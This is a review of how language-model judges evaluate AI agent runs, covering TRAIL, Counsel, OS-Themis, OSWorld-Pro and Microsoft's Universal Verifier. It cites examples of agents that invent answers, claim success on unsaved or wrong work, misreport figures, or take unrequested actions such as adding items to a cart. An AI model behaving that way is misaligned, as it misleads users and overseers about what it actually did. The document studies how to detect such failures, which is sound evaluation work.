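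A judge can be good at naming the faulty step in a failed run but bad at telling whether a run failed. The small Llama judge at the support desk usually named the right step in the faulty runs, but it also flagged nearly every clean one. Testing it on a data set like Who&When, which contains only failed runs, would not have revealed those false alarms.

Some failures also have no faulty step, such as a booking that fails because every hotel is full. A judge that must pick a step will then blame a correct one. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* excludes runs that failed only because of an infrastructure error, which is sensible for testing attribution but leaves out cases that a judge will see in practice.

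*AgentProcessBench* does include successful runs, and between 3.8% of their steps (in function-calling tasks) and 14.0% (in one set of question-answering tasks) were harmful. In failed runs, between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the steps were helpful. The weakest of the five agents had the lowest success rate but a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks, which left it less time to make mistakes. Counting good and bad steps is therefore a poor substitute for checking the result, and how to combine step verdicts is a separate question.

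The judges in AgentProcessBench also gave a verdict on each whole run. Those that labelled steps more accurately tended to judge outcomes more accurately too (correlation 0.81), perhaps only because stronger models are better at both. But some judges with nearly the same accuracy on outcomes, about 57%, differed widely in how accurately they labelled steps.

Failure attribution is most useful when something else, such as a script or a user complaint, has already established that the run failed. If the hotel guest reports that she can't cancel, a judge that points to somewhere near step 24 saves the developer from reading 60 screens. To decide whether the next booking succeeded, the developer needs a judge also tested on successful runs. *CatchBench* (2026) gives separate scores for deciding whether a run failed and for finding the faulty step.

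## TRAIL: one model reading a whole trace or one part at a time

A developer improving an agent usually needs to know about more than the step that made a run fail, because a long run can contain many errors that didn't decide the result but will recur in other runs. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had annotators label every error they could find in 148 runs, 841 errors in all, and tested whether judges could find them too.

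The runs are recorded as traces, which monitoring software writes while an agent works. A trace is made of *spans*, each a single operation such as a call to a language model or a tool. Spans can contain other spans, and an agent's span contains everything the agent did, so a trace forms a tree.

Most of the traces (117) come from GAIA, a set of research questions. For these, a manager agent sends a search agent to look things up on the web. The other 31 come from SWE-bench, where a single agent fixes bugs in real code. To provoke more errors, Deshpande and colleagues gave the coding agent extra rules, such as a limit on the length of its output.

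Four annotators with debugging experience went through the spans in order. For each error they recorded the span, one of more than 20 categories, the evidence and the impact. This took about two hours per trace, including checking. Reviewers went over 63 of the traces and changed about 5% of the spans, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement. But reviewers tend to keep labels they can already see, so two people working independently would probably agree less.

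The judges in the original test got the whole trace in one input and had to list every error with its span and category. On getting both right, the best of the eight judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on the research traces and 5.0% on the coding traces. The coding traces average about 617,000 tokens, and three of the judges couldn't accept them. Judges also got worse at naming the right span as the input got longer (a correlation of −0.38).

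Those token counts make the agent's work look more extensive than it was. An average coding trace has only 33 spans, averaging about 19,000 tokens each, probably because the log of each model call repeats the conversation up to that point. A judge reading the raw file would therefore read the same early messages dozens of times.

### One verdict per span

Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, split the trace up instead. Their framework starts at the *leaves* of the tree, the spans that contain no others. A judge gives each model call two scores from 1 to 5, one for whether it followed instructions and one for whether its reasoning was sound. It also labels outputs that evade the question or report an error. For a tool call, the judge scores whether the call did what it was meant to do. The score for metric p on span s, σ_p(s), counts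 as a pass if it is at least that metric's threshold, τ_p.

The verdicts then move up the tree. By default, a span fails if any of its children fails. One bad tool call therefore fails the agent that made it and the whole trace, and a developer can follow the failures back down to the call. Developers can also choose a looser rule, such as failing a span only when more than a set share of its children fail.

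A second group of measures covers each agent as a whole. The judge scores how well the agent followed its plan, whether its tool calls together covered the goal, whether it repeated calls without progress, and whether the final output answered the request.

### GPT-5.4 inside and outside the framework

Madvil and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on TRAIL twice, once as a judge of whole traces and once as the judge inside their framework:

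| | Research, whole trace | Research, framework | Coding, whole trace | Coding, framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 0.292 | 0.823 | 0.070 | 0.860 |
| Category F1 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.504 | 0.698 |
| Span and category both right | 0.146 | 0.616 | 0.014 | 0.638 |
| Traces too long to read | 6.0% | 0% | 22.6% | 0% |

The last row amounts to seven traces in each set. The whole-trace scores exclude these traces and are therefore based on a slightly easier selection.

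From this contrast, Madvil and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the evaluation method, not the model's capability. They also claim that span-by-span judging makes trace length a "neutral factor". Their evidence on length is thin because they compare research traces, which average 8 spans, with coding traces, which average 33, and give no breakdown by length within either set. The two sets also differ in their tasks, agents and underlying models, so, as in other comparisons of naturally short and long runs, the effect of length can't be separated from these other differences.

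Not every method that divides up the work stays as accurate on the coding traces, either. The judge in *AgentCompass* (2025), which works in several stages and keeps a memory across runs, scored 0.657 for localisation on the research traces and 0.250 on the coding ones. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) used half of the research traces to develop another framework and the other half to test it, so Madvil and colleagues leave that framework out of their comparison.

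### Scores below chance

Localisation here is the share of a judge's reported spans that match a labelled span. This is precision, as defined in the first section, so missed errors don't affect it. Suppose four spans in a trace have labelled errors. A judge that reports only one of the four scores 1.00. A judge that reports all four plus one span without an error scores 0.80, although it is far more useful.

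According to Deshpande and colleagues, 383 of the 977 spans in the research traces contain an error, as do 192 of the 1,010 spans in the coding traces. Under the definition above, a judge that reported every span would therefore score 0.39 on the research traces and 0.19 on the coding traces. GPT-5.4 scored lower on both when it read whole traces, at 0.292 and 0.070.

A judge that picked spans at random should score near the baseline, so a score well below it suggests that something pushes the judge towards the wrong spans. The judge may name the agent's span when the error is in a call inside it, or the model call when the label is on the tool call that followed. It also has to copy a 16-character identifier out of a file of several hundred thousand tokens. Inside the framework, the software keeps track of which span the judge is given, so this copying error can't happen.

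If that is a large part of the problem, numbering the spans 1 to 33, removing the repeated history and giving the judge the whole trace again would be a much cheaper fix than judging every span separately. Madvil and colleagues did not try this. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports a partial test, in which a GPT-4o judge got a list of steps with their names, status and attributes. The judge never named the exact labelled step in TRAIL, and it came within two steps on only 18% of traces. But GPT-4o is much older than GPT-5.4, so the result may not hold for the newer model.

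Category F1 does count missed errors, but it only checks whether the judge found the right kinds of error, not where they are. On that measure, the framework beats whole-trace GPT-5.4 by 26% on research traces and 38% on coding traces, much smaller gains than the 2.8-fold and 12-fold improvements in localisation. GPT-5.4 evidently recognised many of the errors when it read the whole trace, but attached them to the wrong spans.

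### Is the method really the bottleneck?

Madvil and colleagues tested several models on whole traces but only GPT-5.4 inside the framework, so their results don't show that the method matters and the model doesn't. A weaker model might do badly inside the framework too.

Their other argument is that newer models are no better at reading whole traces. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.259 for localisation on the research traces in their test, while Deshpande and colleagues had reported 0.546 for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A real decline that large in one generation would be surprising. The two teams may have prompted or scored the judges differently, or the newer model may report more errors, including real ones that the annotators overlooked. But on the coding traces, Gemini 3.1 Pro's category F1 was more than twice that of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.330 against 0.148).

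The framework also makes far more model calls. If each measure that needs a model takes one call, a coding trace with 33 spans needs between 65 and 130 calls, while the whole-trace judge needs one. Madvil and colleagues don't report the cost. Extra calls alone probably don't explain the gain, though. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which presents a staged method for finding the critical error in a run, tested a control that repeated a direct prompt 40 times and took the majority answer. The control used slightly more tokens than the staged method but was less accurate, at 29.6%. Nobody has published the same control for TRAIL.

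A second model then translated the framework's scores and reasons into TRAIL's categories. Madvil and colleagues consider this a handicap for the framework, since the whole-trace judges saw the list of categories in their prompt and could fit their answers to it. This is a fair point, but the translation also gave each reported span an extra pass that the whole-trace judges didn't get.

Some of the labels are also inconsistent or wrong. In one trace, the agent called a scrolling tool with malformed arguments at four consecutive steps. The annotators put the error on the tool call at the first two steps and on the model call at the other two. A judge that reports both spans every time would be right only half the time. Madvil and colleagues found this inconsistency themselves. They also describe a label that says an agent repeated a search with empty arguments, when it had simplified its query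 after an error message and the second search worked. A localisation score of 0.82 to 0.86 is surprisingly high given labels like these, and the paper doesn't explain how the framework chooses one span when a model call and its tool call both fail.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) has cleaner labels and would be a good dataset for repeating the comparison. Its 1,000 research runs were selected so that the error can be proved from the run itself and the boundaries of each span are clear.

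Madvil and colleagues work at Deepchecks, which offers software for evaluating agents, so their result also serves as advertising and an independent repeat would help. TRAIL's creators work at Patronus AI, whose *Percival Overview* promotes a tool that finds errors in traces. In August 2026, the leaderboard on Patronus AI's *TRAIL* page still listed only results from May 2025, so it provides no outside check on the Deepchecks figures.

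None of these scores measures whether the agent completed its task. The annotators found at least one error in 144 of the 148 traces, so a perfect span judge combined with the default rule would fail all 144, including many good ones. Madvil and colleagues count 44 traces with labelled errors and an overall quality rating of at least 3.5 out of 5. One of these traces has a perfect 5.0, and its only labelled error is a missing tag at the end of a plan. The framework caught the missing tag, which helps a developer who wants to fix the prompt, but the default rule fails the whole trace because of it.

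So the experiment is good evidence that a model that judges spans one at a time identifies labelled spans much more reliably than one that searches a raw trace. It is weak evidence that the choice of model doesn't matter, and it provides no evidence about verdicts on whether a task was completed.

### Two airflow figures from a video

Madvil and colleagues discuss one research trace in which span checks are not enough. The user wants two airflow figures from a YouTube channel's tests of two products, the "Cheater" and the "Cheater Beater". The search agent tries to scroll down a page, calls the tool with the wrong arguments and gets an error, then makes much the same mistake again. It reports that it couldn't find the numbers, but the manager agent answers "1325, 1250" anyway.

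| Labelled error | Checks on single spans | Measures of the whole agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed tool call | Caught | Missed |
| Poor retrieval | Missed | Caught |
| Repeated effort without progress | Missed | Caught |
| Invented answer | Caught, according to the paper | Caught |

The malformed call is visible in one place because the tool returned an error message. Detecting poor retrieval requires looking at the search results together, since each search may be sensible in itself even though none of them returned the figures. Repetition is also hard to detect by scoring one call at a time, because the third failed scroll looks much like the first.

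The last row is doubtful. In its summary of this trace, the paper quotes an objection from a span check that the agent invented the figures, but that objection doesn't appear in the full trace in the appendix. There, the two relevant model calls do get a failing score of 2, but the reasons given for the scores are favorable. One is that the agent "responsibly provided approximate values", and the other is that the reply correctly gives the two figures. The measure of the whole agent clearly identified the answer as fabricated. Checking every step had the same weakness at Mohammadi's support desk, where the judge accepted invented promises.

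That leaves the malformed call as the only one of the four errors that the span checks diagnosed clearly and the whole-agent measures missed. It also weakens the claim that length no longer matters, because a measure of the whole agent has to take in everything the agent did. Madvil and colleagues don't explain how they fit a million-token trace into that judgement, but their results suggest that it works to some degree. The framework reached an F1 of 0.67 on wasted or repeated effort and 0.58 on losing track of earlier context, an error on which nearly all the original judges scored zero. But they published no benchmark scores for either half alone, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

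### Judging a step before anyone knows how it turns out

Unlike a judge that reads a finished trace, a judge that supervises a running agent can't see what each decision will lead to. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) tested judges under this constraint. Two open-weight agents handled customer-service requests for a simulated shop, and one of them also did data analysis in code. For each step, the judge saw the conversation up to that point, the list of available tools and the agent's next message or tool call. It didn't see the result of that call, any later steps or its own earlier verdicts.

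Three data scientists then read the complete runs, 225 in total, and graded each of the 1,131 errors that the judges had flagged. A flag could be right in both place and reason, right in place but poorly reasoned, or unjustified. Adding up the published counts gives:

| Judge | Flags | Right step | Right step and right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 59% | 35% |
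| Qwen3 235B | 248 | 87% | 60% |

The paper's headline figures are higher, about 88% for the step and 65% for the reason, and probably come from a subset of the runs. The three people agreed well with each other on the 15 runs they all graded (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They read each judge's explanation before they graded it, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

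These figures, like those for localisation on TRAIL, measure only precision, because nobody searched the runs for errors the judges had missed. Qwen3 has the highest percentages, but it correctly flagged 216 steps, while GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning correctly flagged 362 on the same runs. GPT-OSS-120B is the better choice for a developer who wants to find as many faults as possible, even though a slightly larger share of its flags are wrong.

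Some faults are visible only in hindsight. In the hotel booking, a judge under Counsel's conditions would find nothing wrong at step 23, because it wouldn't yet see the page with the unticked box. It could catch the problem at step 24 at the earliest.

Omissions are even harder to judge, because a support-desk agent that hasn't checked eligibility may still do so before the refund goes out. Counsel's prompt tells the judge to assume that if the agent says it will do something, it will do it at the next step, unless the run ends there. Judges still sometimes objected too early. In one of the paper's examples, the annotator rejected a judge's flag on a reasonable intermediate step in a data-analysis task.

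In return, a judge that doesn't know the result can't mark the agent down for bad luck or give it credit for a lucky guess, which may be hard to avoid once the judge knows how the run ended.

The annotators saw the whole run and the judges did not, so some of their disagreements must come from that difference. But it can't be the main cause of all the unjustified flags, because GPT-OSS-120B had 41% of its flags rejected at low reasoning effort and only 16% at high, with the same restricted view. Measuring the effect of hindsight would require running the same judge on the same steps with and without the rest of the run, which Pisupati and colleagues did not do.

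A judge that works without hindsight can give its verdict in time to change the run. If it noticed the empty box at step 24, it could stop the agent before it paid for the room. Pisupati and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-5 mini as the agent in the simulated shop. A judge checked each of the agent's outputs and could send it back once with a criticism. They tested several sets of 20 example criticisms, putting each set in the judge's prompt in one version and the agent's prompt in another, and ran each version through all 115 tasks ten times. Only one version did significantly better than its baseline without examples. In that version, the judge saw only criticisms that the annotators had fully endorsed. The improvement was small, and with six such comparisons, one might be significant by chance.

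## OS-Themis and OSWorld-Pro: checking milestones along the run

Checking milestones is a compromise between judging every step and giving one verdict at the end. A *milestone* is an intermediate state that a run must reach to complete the task, and the judge checks only whether the run reached each one. In *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark that simulates a software company, each task had its own checkpoints, each worth some number of points. An agent received half its score in proportion to the points it collected, and the other half only if it passed every checkpoint.

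Writing checkpoints for every new task is slow. In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead have language models choose the milestones after the run has ended. Their system judges agents that operate phones, desktops and websites through the screen.

### Four models judge a photo

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to take a photo. The agent opens the list of apps (step 1), taps Camera (step 2), closes a tip about the zoom (step 3), taps the shutter (step 4) and reports that it has finished (step 5). Four models, or one model in four roles, then judge the run.

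The *Selector* reads the agent's log and picks the steps that matter for the outcome. For each one, it writes down what should be visible afterwards and why that is important. Here it would probably pick step 2, after which the camera preview should be on screen, and step 4, after which there should be a new photo.

The *Verifier* checks these milestones one at a time by comparing the screenshots from before and after the action. If the camera was in video mode, the screenshot after step 4 shows a running timer instead of a new thumbnail. The Verifier then marks the milestone as failed and describes what the screenshots show.

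The *Reviewer* looks for gaps in the list, such as a requirement without a milestone, a criterion that is too lenient, or a later action that may have undone an earlier success. It might object that a flash on the screen doesn't prove that the phone saved the photo. The Selector and the Verifier then go back to the run to resolve the objection. The Reviewer can raise objections in at most two rounds.

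The *Judge* bases its verdict on the whole exchange, not on the number of milestones passed. It can accept a run with a failed milestone if the agent recovered, or reject one in which every milestone passed if the Reviewer's objection was right.

Going by the published prompts, only the Verifier sees screenshots. The other three work from the agent's log, which includes its written reasoning, and from each other's findings. In the main test, a run had 20 steps and seven milestones on average, and judging it took 14 model calls, about 165,000 input tokens and nearly two minutes.

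### 1,409 balanced runs

To test the system, Li and colleagues collected 1,409 runs from five existing benchmarks, 700 of them successful and 709 failed according to the benchmarks' own scripts. They compared OS-Themis with two simpler methods. One, taken from a project called DigiRL, checks the screens in sequence and accepts the run as soon as one of them seems to meet the goal. The other, from ZeroGUI, judges only the last two screens. The table shows averages over eight models:

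| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens in sequence (DigiRL) | 62.8% | 61.3% | 53.5% |
| Last two screens (ZeroGUI) | 73.9% | 85.8% | 57.4% |
| OS-Themis | 81.6% | 90.9% | 70.4% |

OS-Themis is 18.8 points more accurate than checking screens in sequence and 7.7 points more accurate than judging the last two.

In the sequential method, every extra screen is another chance to accept a failed run by mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of screens and its errors are independent, it will accept about a third of failed runs with 20 steps. With Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest open-weight model in the test, the published precision and recall imply that the method accepted 34% of failed runs.

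The averages also include GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which worked badly with the simpler methods. GPT-5 mini accepted no runs under the sequential method and only 2.9% of the successful runs when it saw the last two screens. Without these two models, the accuracy gains shrink to 16.9 and 5.9 points. The gain over judging from the last two screens was 8.4 points with Qwen3-VL-235B but only 2.4 with the 32-billion-parameter version.

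A more serious limitation is that neither rival reads the whole run at once. OS-Themis had far more evidence than a judge with two screenshots, so the test can't show how much of the gain comes from checking milestones. *VeriCUA* compares OS-Themis with a single-pass judge and a checklist judge on the same runs.

The prompts may also have helped. Li and colleagues refined them in response to errors in their experiments, and some of the rules look fitted to the benchmarks' scripts. For example, the Judge must reject a correct answer if the agent did not deliver it inside the expected function call.

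Li and colleagues also ran OS-Themis on AgentRewardBench, the older set of web runs, and compared it with judges that give a single verdict. With Qwen3-VL-235B, OS-Themis had higher precision than the plain judge (76.1% against 67.5%) but much lower recall (54.4% against 81.7%). Since the test had 295 successful runs and 811 failed ones, these figures imply a balanced accuracy of about 74% for OS-Themis and 84% for the plain judge, so the simpler method was better overall on this set.

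Li and colleagues give two explanations for the low recall. The more convincing one is that many of the successful runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recorded its actions without any reasoning, so a Selector that works from the agent's log had little information to use. They also blame the shortage of successful runs, but recall is calculated from those runs alone, so their share of the total can't lower it directly.

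### Evidence dilution

Li and colleagues designed the system to prevent what they call *evidence dilution*, in which many trivial successes hide the one failure that decides the outcome. A judge that has seen 30 correct clicks may treat a missing save as minor.

They tested this by removing one role at a time, using Qwen3-VL-235B throughout. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall:

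| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Failed runs accepted, of 709 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.0% | 92.8% | 82.3% | 45 |
| Without the Selector | 83.3% | 79.7% | 88.9% | 158 |
| Without the Verifier | 81.9% | 77.2% | 90.1% | 186 |
| Without the Reviewer | 86.9% | 85.7% | 88.4% | 103 |
| Without the Judge | 52.5% | 89.7% | 5.0% | 4 |

Without the Selector, the system checks every step and accepts more than three times as many failed runs as the complete version. This is consistent with evidence dilution, since the Judge reads a long list of passes on steps that hardly matter.

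Another explanation is possible, because the Selector also writes the specific goal for each check. When Li and colleagues kept the chosen milestones but removed those goals, precision fell from 92.8% to 84.6%. They don't say what the Verifier checked each step against when there was no Selector. If it had no specific goals then either, their absence could account for more than half of the lost precision, and dilution for the rest.

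Choosing the milestones may not be the hardest part. Li and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model in every role, then upgraded one role at a time to Qwen3-VL-235B. A larger Selector raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, while a larger Verifier or Judge raised it by about 3.

### A note that was never saved

The Reviewer mainly makes the system stricter. It prevents about 59 false acceptances but causes about 43 false rejections, so accuracy rises by only 1.1 points.

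A user wants "Hello, World!" added to the top of a note in Markor, a text editor for Android. The agent opens the app, opens the right note, taps at the beginning of the text and types "Hello, world!" with a lowercase w. It then reports success without saving.

The Selector chose four milestones: the app is open, the note is open, the cursor is at the top, and the greeting appears there. The fourth milestone quoted the greeting with a small w, as the agent had typed it, instead of the capital W the user had written. The Verifier passed all four milestones and approved the capitalisation, and the Judge accepted the run based only on these results. The Reviewer then flagged the capitalisation, the missing save and the cursor position. After another round of checks, the Judge correctly rejected the run.

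Any method that picks milestones after reading the run risks the Selector's mistake, because the agent's version of the task can end up in the criteria. Writing the milestones from the request alone avoids this error.

Removing the Judge has the largest effect. The system then accepts a run only if every milestone passes, and it recognises only 5% of the successful runs. Agents do often make harmless mistakes along the way, as Li and colleagues explain, but 5% is very low for runs with about seven milestones. If milestones pass independently, that rate implies that the Verifier passes only about 65% of them in successful runs. The Verifier is instructed to answer "uncertain" whenever the evidence is incomplete, which may explain many of the missing passes.

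### Training an agent on the verdicts

Li and colleagues also used the verdicts for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour in accepted runs more likely. Two small agents trained on 96 phone tasks, with a different judge each time. The table shows their success rates on AndroidWorld, a separate benchmark of phone tasks scored by scripts:

| Judge during training | 4B agent | 8B agent |
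|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SEAgent, a trained judge | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| Last two screens, Qwen3-VL-235B | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.3% | 54.7% |

OS-Themis gave the best results for both agents. In a larger trial with 1,024 tasks, the 4B agent's score rose from 45.3% to 55.6%, but no other judge was tested, so the extra tasks may have contributed as much to the improvement as the milestones did.

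In the test on 1,409 runs, the last-two-screens judge with the large model and OS-Themis with the small one performed almost identically, with accuracies of 79.6% and 79.3%, precision of about 86% and recall of about 70%. Yet in the table, the agents trained with these two judges differ by 4.8 points for the 4B agent and 1.7 for the 8B agent. Either the judges make different kinds of error that these measures don't capture, or training results vary a good deal by chance. Li and colleagues give no margins of error.

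They justify the strict Reviewer with a short derivation. Let p be the share of the agent's runs that succeed, ρ the judge's recall and α its false acceptance rate. The average reward that the agent receives is then

pρ + (1 − p)α = α + (ρ − α)p

Training pushes this reward up. A small increase in p raises the reward by ρ − α times that increase, so the useful part of the signal is proportional to ρ − α. If the judge accepts bad runs as often as good ones, this difference is zero and the agent learns nothing.

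But ρ − α gives recall and false acceptances equal weight, which makes it equivalent to balanced accuracy. The Reviewer barely changes it, raising it from 0.74 to 0.76. Strictness matters more when a developer is selecting runs for a model to imitate. In a pool where 10% of runs succeed, like the one in the first section, the Reviewer would raise precision from 40% to 59%.

In the filtering test, Li and colleagues used OS-Themis to select training data from 15,110 phone runs. The 4B agent gained 6.9 points and the 8B agent gained 5.0 after training on the selected runs, more than with either rival filter. Training on all the runs made both agents worse.

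### Four labels for every step

The scripts behind those 1,409 runs record only whether each run succeeded, so they can't show whether a judge is right about a single milestone. For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) had people label the progress of desktop agents step by step. Their data set has 305 tasks and 2,814 *subgoals* (their word for milestones), about nine per task. The runs average 55 steps.

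A language model drafted the subgoals and people corrected them. In the example from the annotators' guidelines, a user wants the agent to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. Each of these four actions is a subgoal. For every step of a run, an annotator answers four questions:

1. Which subgoal is the agent working on?
2. Is that subgoal feasible in this environment?
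3. Does the step make visible progress towards it?
4. Does the step complete it?

A click on "New Slide" targets the second subgoal. If the slide appears, the step advances and completes that subgoal. If the menu has no such option because of a software fault, the subgoal is infeasible, and the answers to the last two questions must be no.

This produced 67,264 labels and took more than 5,000 hours of work. A reviewer also labelled each run before seeing the annotator's answers. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels ranged from 0.85 for feasibility to 0.99 for the targeted subgoal, which is very high agreement.

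Wang and colleagues then gave the same job to language models. The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort, with the human reviewers. The step scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no".

| Level | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Targeted subgoal | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Step | Feasibility | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Step | Progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
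| Step | Completion | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Step | Average of the four | 82.0 | 95.4 |
| Subgoal | Correct final status | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| Task | 100 minus the average error in the share of subgoals completed | 93.0 | 96.0 |

The judge is nearly as good as a person at telling whether the agent completed a subgoal. Agents completed about 65% of the subgoals, so a judge that marked every subgoal complete would be right only that often, far below 94.1%. The step score for completion is somewhat inflated, though, because it excludes every step where the judge had already answered an earlier question wrong.

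The judge's main weakness is recognizing when a subgoal is infeasible. People considered the targeted subgoal infeasible on 15.3% of the steps, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so on only 5.1%, or 9.7% with reasoning switched off. A judge that misses a broken menu will mark the agent down for failing to use it. Feasibility can also be hard for people to judge, because an option hidden in an unopened submenu looks the same as one that doesn't exist.

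None of these scores measures how often the judge is right about a whole run. If the judge were right about each of nine subgoals 94.1% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all nine right in about 58% of runs. Errors probably cluster in difficult runs, so the real figure should be higher. This figure matters because Wang and colleagues rank agents by the share of tasks in which this judge finds every feasible subgoal completed. The top five agents score between 74.8% and 77.7%, too close to rank reliably.

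### Half a gigabyte in one request

Wang and colleagues first sent a separate request for every combination of step and subgoal, about 500 for a run of average length, not counting follow-up questions. They then sent one request per step, with a list of the subgoals that earlier steps had targeted. This needed far fewer requests, but each had to wait for the one before it, which was slow.

The final version sends everything in a single request, with a screenshot for each step, and the judge returns all the labels at once. A long run can contain hundreds of screenshots, or about 500 megabytes. Only the three GPT-5.6 models accepted such requests. Claude, Gemini and open-weight models returned errors about the request size, the number of images or the context window.

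The single request is at least affordable. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort cost about $250 for all 305 runs, or 82 cents each. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three, cost about 5 cents per run and still got 91.2% of the subgoals right. Wang and colleagues don't report how accurate the two earlier versions were, so it is unclear whether reading the whole run at once is less accurate than checking each step separately, as OS-Themis does.

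### What partial credit reveals

A check of the final result gives an agent zero whether it fails at the first subgoal or the ninth. Scoring milestones distinguishes these agents and can change which one looks better. Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of the tasks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Opus completed only 85.6% of all feasible subgoals, compared with 93.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be because Opus tends to fail earlier when it fails, which leaves more subgoals undone.

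The step labels also show wasted effort. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.9 steps per completed subgoal, while MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, averaged 21.2. In one run, Claude Opus 5 took 59 steps unrelated to the task but eventually completed every subgoal.

### Missed, bypassed and undone milestones

As with the hotel milestones, the grader checks only what is on the list. In OSWorld-Pro, a step that serves no subgoal gets the label "none" and doesn't affect the completion score. If Opus had deleted a colleague's file during its 59 irrelevant steps, the run would still have counted as a full success. Wang and colleagues argue that judging the process helps expose agents that reach the right result by improper means, but a score based only on completed subgoals can't do this. The Reviewer in OS-Themis reduces the problem because it can add missing checks, but it can still overlook some.

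An agent can also complete a task by a valid route that misses a milestone, which is especially a problem for fixed checkpoints. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Agent Company*, which documents a new version of that benchmark, some of the original scoring scripts reject correct answers over small formatting differences, and others require results that the task never mentioned.

OSWorld-Pro has a similar problem with the order of subgoals. Each step may target only the current subgoal or the next one. In the presentation task, an agent could sensibly save the file under its new name first, then add the slide and save again. The result would be the same, but no label would properly fit the early save. Wang and colleagues avoid many such cases by leaving out tasks whose subgoals don't depend on each other, so their results may not apply to those tasks. OS-Themis is more flexible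 because its Selector is given the agent's route before it chooses the milestones.

Finally, an agent can reach a milestone and later undo it, as happened with the hotel filter. OSWorld-Pro counts a subgoal as completed if any step has that label, so an agent that titled the new slide correctly and then deleted the slide would keep the credit for both subgoals. The OS-Themis prompts, however, instruct the Selector to look for later actions that might reverse a success, and the Judge to reject a run if one did.

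Even with those instructions, the system might miss the mistake in the hotel booking. The agent didn't notice the box come unticked at step 23, so its log wouldn't mention it. If the Selector picked step 23 at all, it would probably set the goal as showing hotels in the new neighbourhood, and the Verifier would mark that as met. The system has a better chance at step 38, where the agent opens the room. If the Selector sets the goal for that step as "a refundable room under €150 is on screen", the Verifier will check for the cancellation terms, which are visible in that step's screenshot.

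## The Universal Verifier: scoring a run against a list of requirements

A requirement is something the user asked for, such as a refundable room. Unlike a milestone, it doesn't depend on the route the agent takes, so a judge can list the requirements before reading the run. This prevents the agent's mistakes from getting into the criteria, as one did in OS-Themis. But the judge has to write the list without information from the run, such as whether the hotel is full or the site requires a login.

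The Universal Verifier, which Microsoft Research published in April 2026, writes its list of requirements from the request alone. In an early version, Rosset and colleagues had a single model call write the list and score the run, and the model tended to write lenient requirements that the run already met. They then separated the two steps. *VeriCUA* describes a judge that writes its list after inspecting the environment or the recording. This lets the judge allow for actual conditions, but it may also lead to lenient requirements again.

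The Universal Verifier's lists also contain some milestones. For a question about the price of a window seat, 2 of the 13 points are for opening AirAsia's site and running the right search.

### Sixty-five model calls for one run

The verifier judges web agents from the request, the list of actions, the screenshots and the final answer. It works in eight stages:

1. A model writes the requirements and gives each a number of points. Another call checks whether any of them depend on each other.
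2. The model scores the run from the agent's actions and text, without images.
3. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every requirement. This takes one call per screenshot, and a cheaper model can do it.
4. For each requirement, the software keeps the few screenshots with the highest ratings. If two are tied, it keeps the later one.
5. The model examines those screenshots, decides which conditional requirements apply, and checks whether the list made any wrong assumptions about the site.
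6. The model scores the run again with the visual evidence, which overrides anything the agent claimed.
7. A separate call looks for unrequested side effects.
8. A final call decides whether the user's goal was achieved.

An optional further stage locates and classifies each failure in the run. For a typical run with 47 screenshots and three requirements, the eight stages took 65 calls, 47 of them to rate the screenshots.

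The verifier scores the run twice, once without the screenshots and once with them, to catch unsupported claims. A model that sees the screenshots may use them to fill in facts the agent never established, so a difference between the two scores is a warning sign. In one run, the verifier caught an agent that had opened a research paper and reported that a model improved image captioning by 6.2%, when the abstract on the screen gave 2.8%. The verifier also distinguishes between kinds of missing evidence. It accepts a report that a business has no online booking if none of its pages offers any, but it rejects a price that appears on no page.

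This is close to the separate check of claims that the support-desk experiment lacked, but Rosset and colleagues don't report how many false claims it misses or how the verifier performs without it.

The search for side effects addresses the main weakness of any list written in advance, which is that it can't anticipate everything an agent might do. In one task, the user only wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, but the agent also added the sensor to the shopping cart. No requirement covered that, but the search found it. Judges on AgentHorizon scored lowest on this kind of failure, so a dedicated check makes sense. Across three web benchmarks, the Universal Verifier reported at most two side effects per 100 runs. Nobody labelled side effects separately in those runs, so they may be rare or the verifier may miss many of them.

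### Blueberries behind a login wall

The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

process score = (sum of points earned on applicable requirements) / (sum of maximum points on applicable requirements)

A requirement may depend on a condition that nobody can check in advance. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a user who wants organic blueberries or, if there are none, non-organic ones. If the condition turns out not to hold, the requirement drops out of both sums.

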